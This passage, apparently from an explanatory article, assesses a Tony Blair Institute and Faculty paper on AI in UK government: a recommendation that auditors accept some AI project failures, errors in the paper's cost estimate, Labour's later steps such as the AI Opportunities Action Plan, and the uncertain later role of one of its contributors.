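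TBI and Faculty's recommendation that the National Audit Office accept a certain rate of failure in some AI projects deserves more suspicion. The office checks whether public money is well spent. There is a good argument for the recommendation, because officials who fear criticism for every failure will not experiment. But suppliers are paid for many failed projects too, so they benefit from looser auditing, and the advice would be more convincing from people with no commercial interest in it.

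A government should obtain its own figures before spending the money, because TBI's estimate contains errors. Readers can see these errors because TBI published its working, and they do not make the recommendations wrong.

### What the government took up

After Labour won the election in July 2024, some of its early decisions resembled the paper's proposals. The new government brought together the Central Digital and Data Office and the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, as TBI had suggested, but placed them in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. TBI had wanted them in the prime minister's office, where they would have had more authority over other departments.

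The technology secretary then asked Matt Clifford, a technology investor, to write the UK Government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which appeared in January 2025. Clifford recommended expanding the AI Research Resource at least twentyfold by 2030. TBI had wanted to enlarge the same facility faster, in "the shortest possible timeframe".

Clifford and Patrick Vallance, who became science minister after the election, had both reviewed the TBI and Faculty paper before publication, so people close to the new government knew its proposals well. That is weak evidence of influence, because the same small group of advisers was already discussing these ideas, and Clifford may have shaped TBI's thinking as much as TBI shaped his.

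### After May 2024

Kakkad's post since then is unclear. By 25 March 2025 Jakob Mökander was TBI's Director of Science and Technology Policy, and he gave evidence under that title to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee for *Financing and Scaling UK science and technology* (2025). Alexander Iosad, TBI's director of government innovation policy, leads its research on governing in the age of AI, according to an undated profile from GRC World Forums. Kakkad is not credited in *A New National Purpose*, the May 2025 biosecurity report by Stanley, Macon-Cooney and colleagues.

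Kakkad's last documented role is as a contributor to the May 2024 paper with Faculty. Kakkad may since have left TBI or moved to work that isn't publicly credited.
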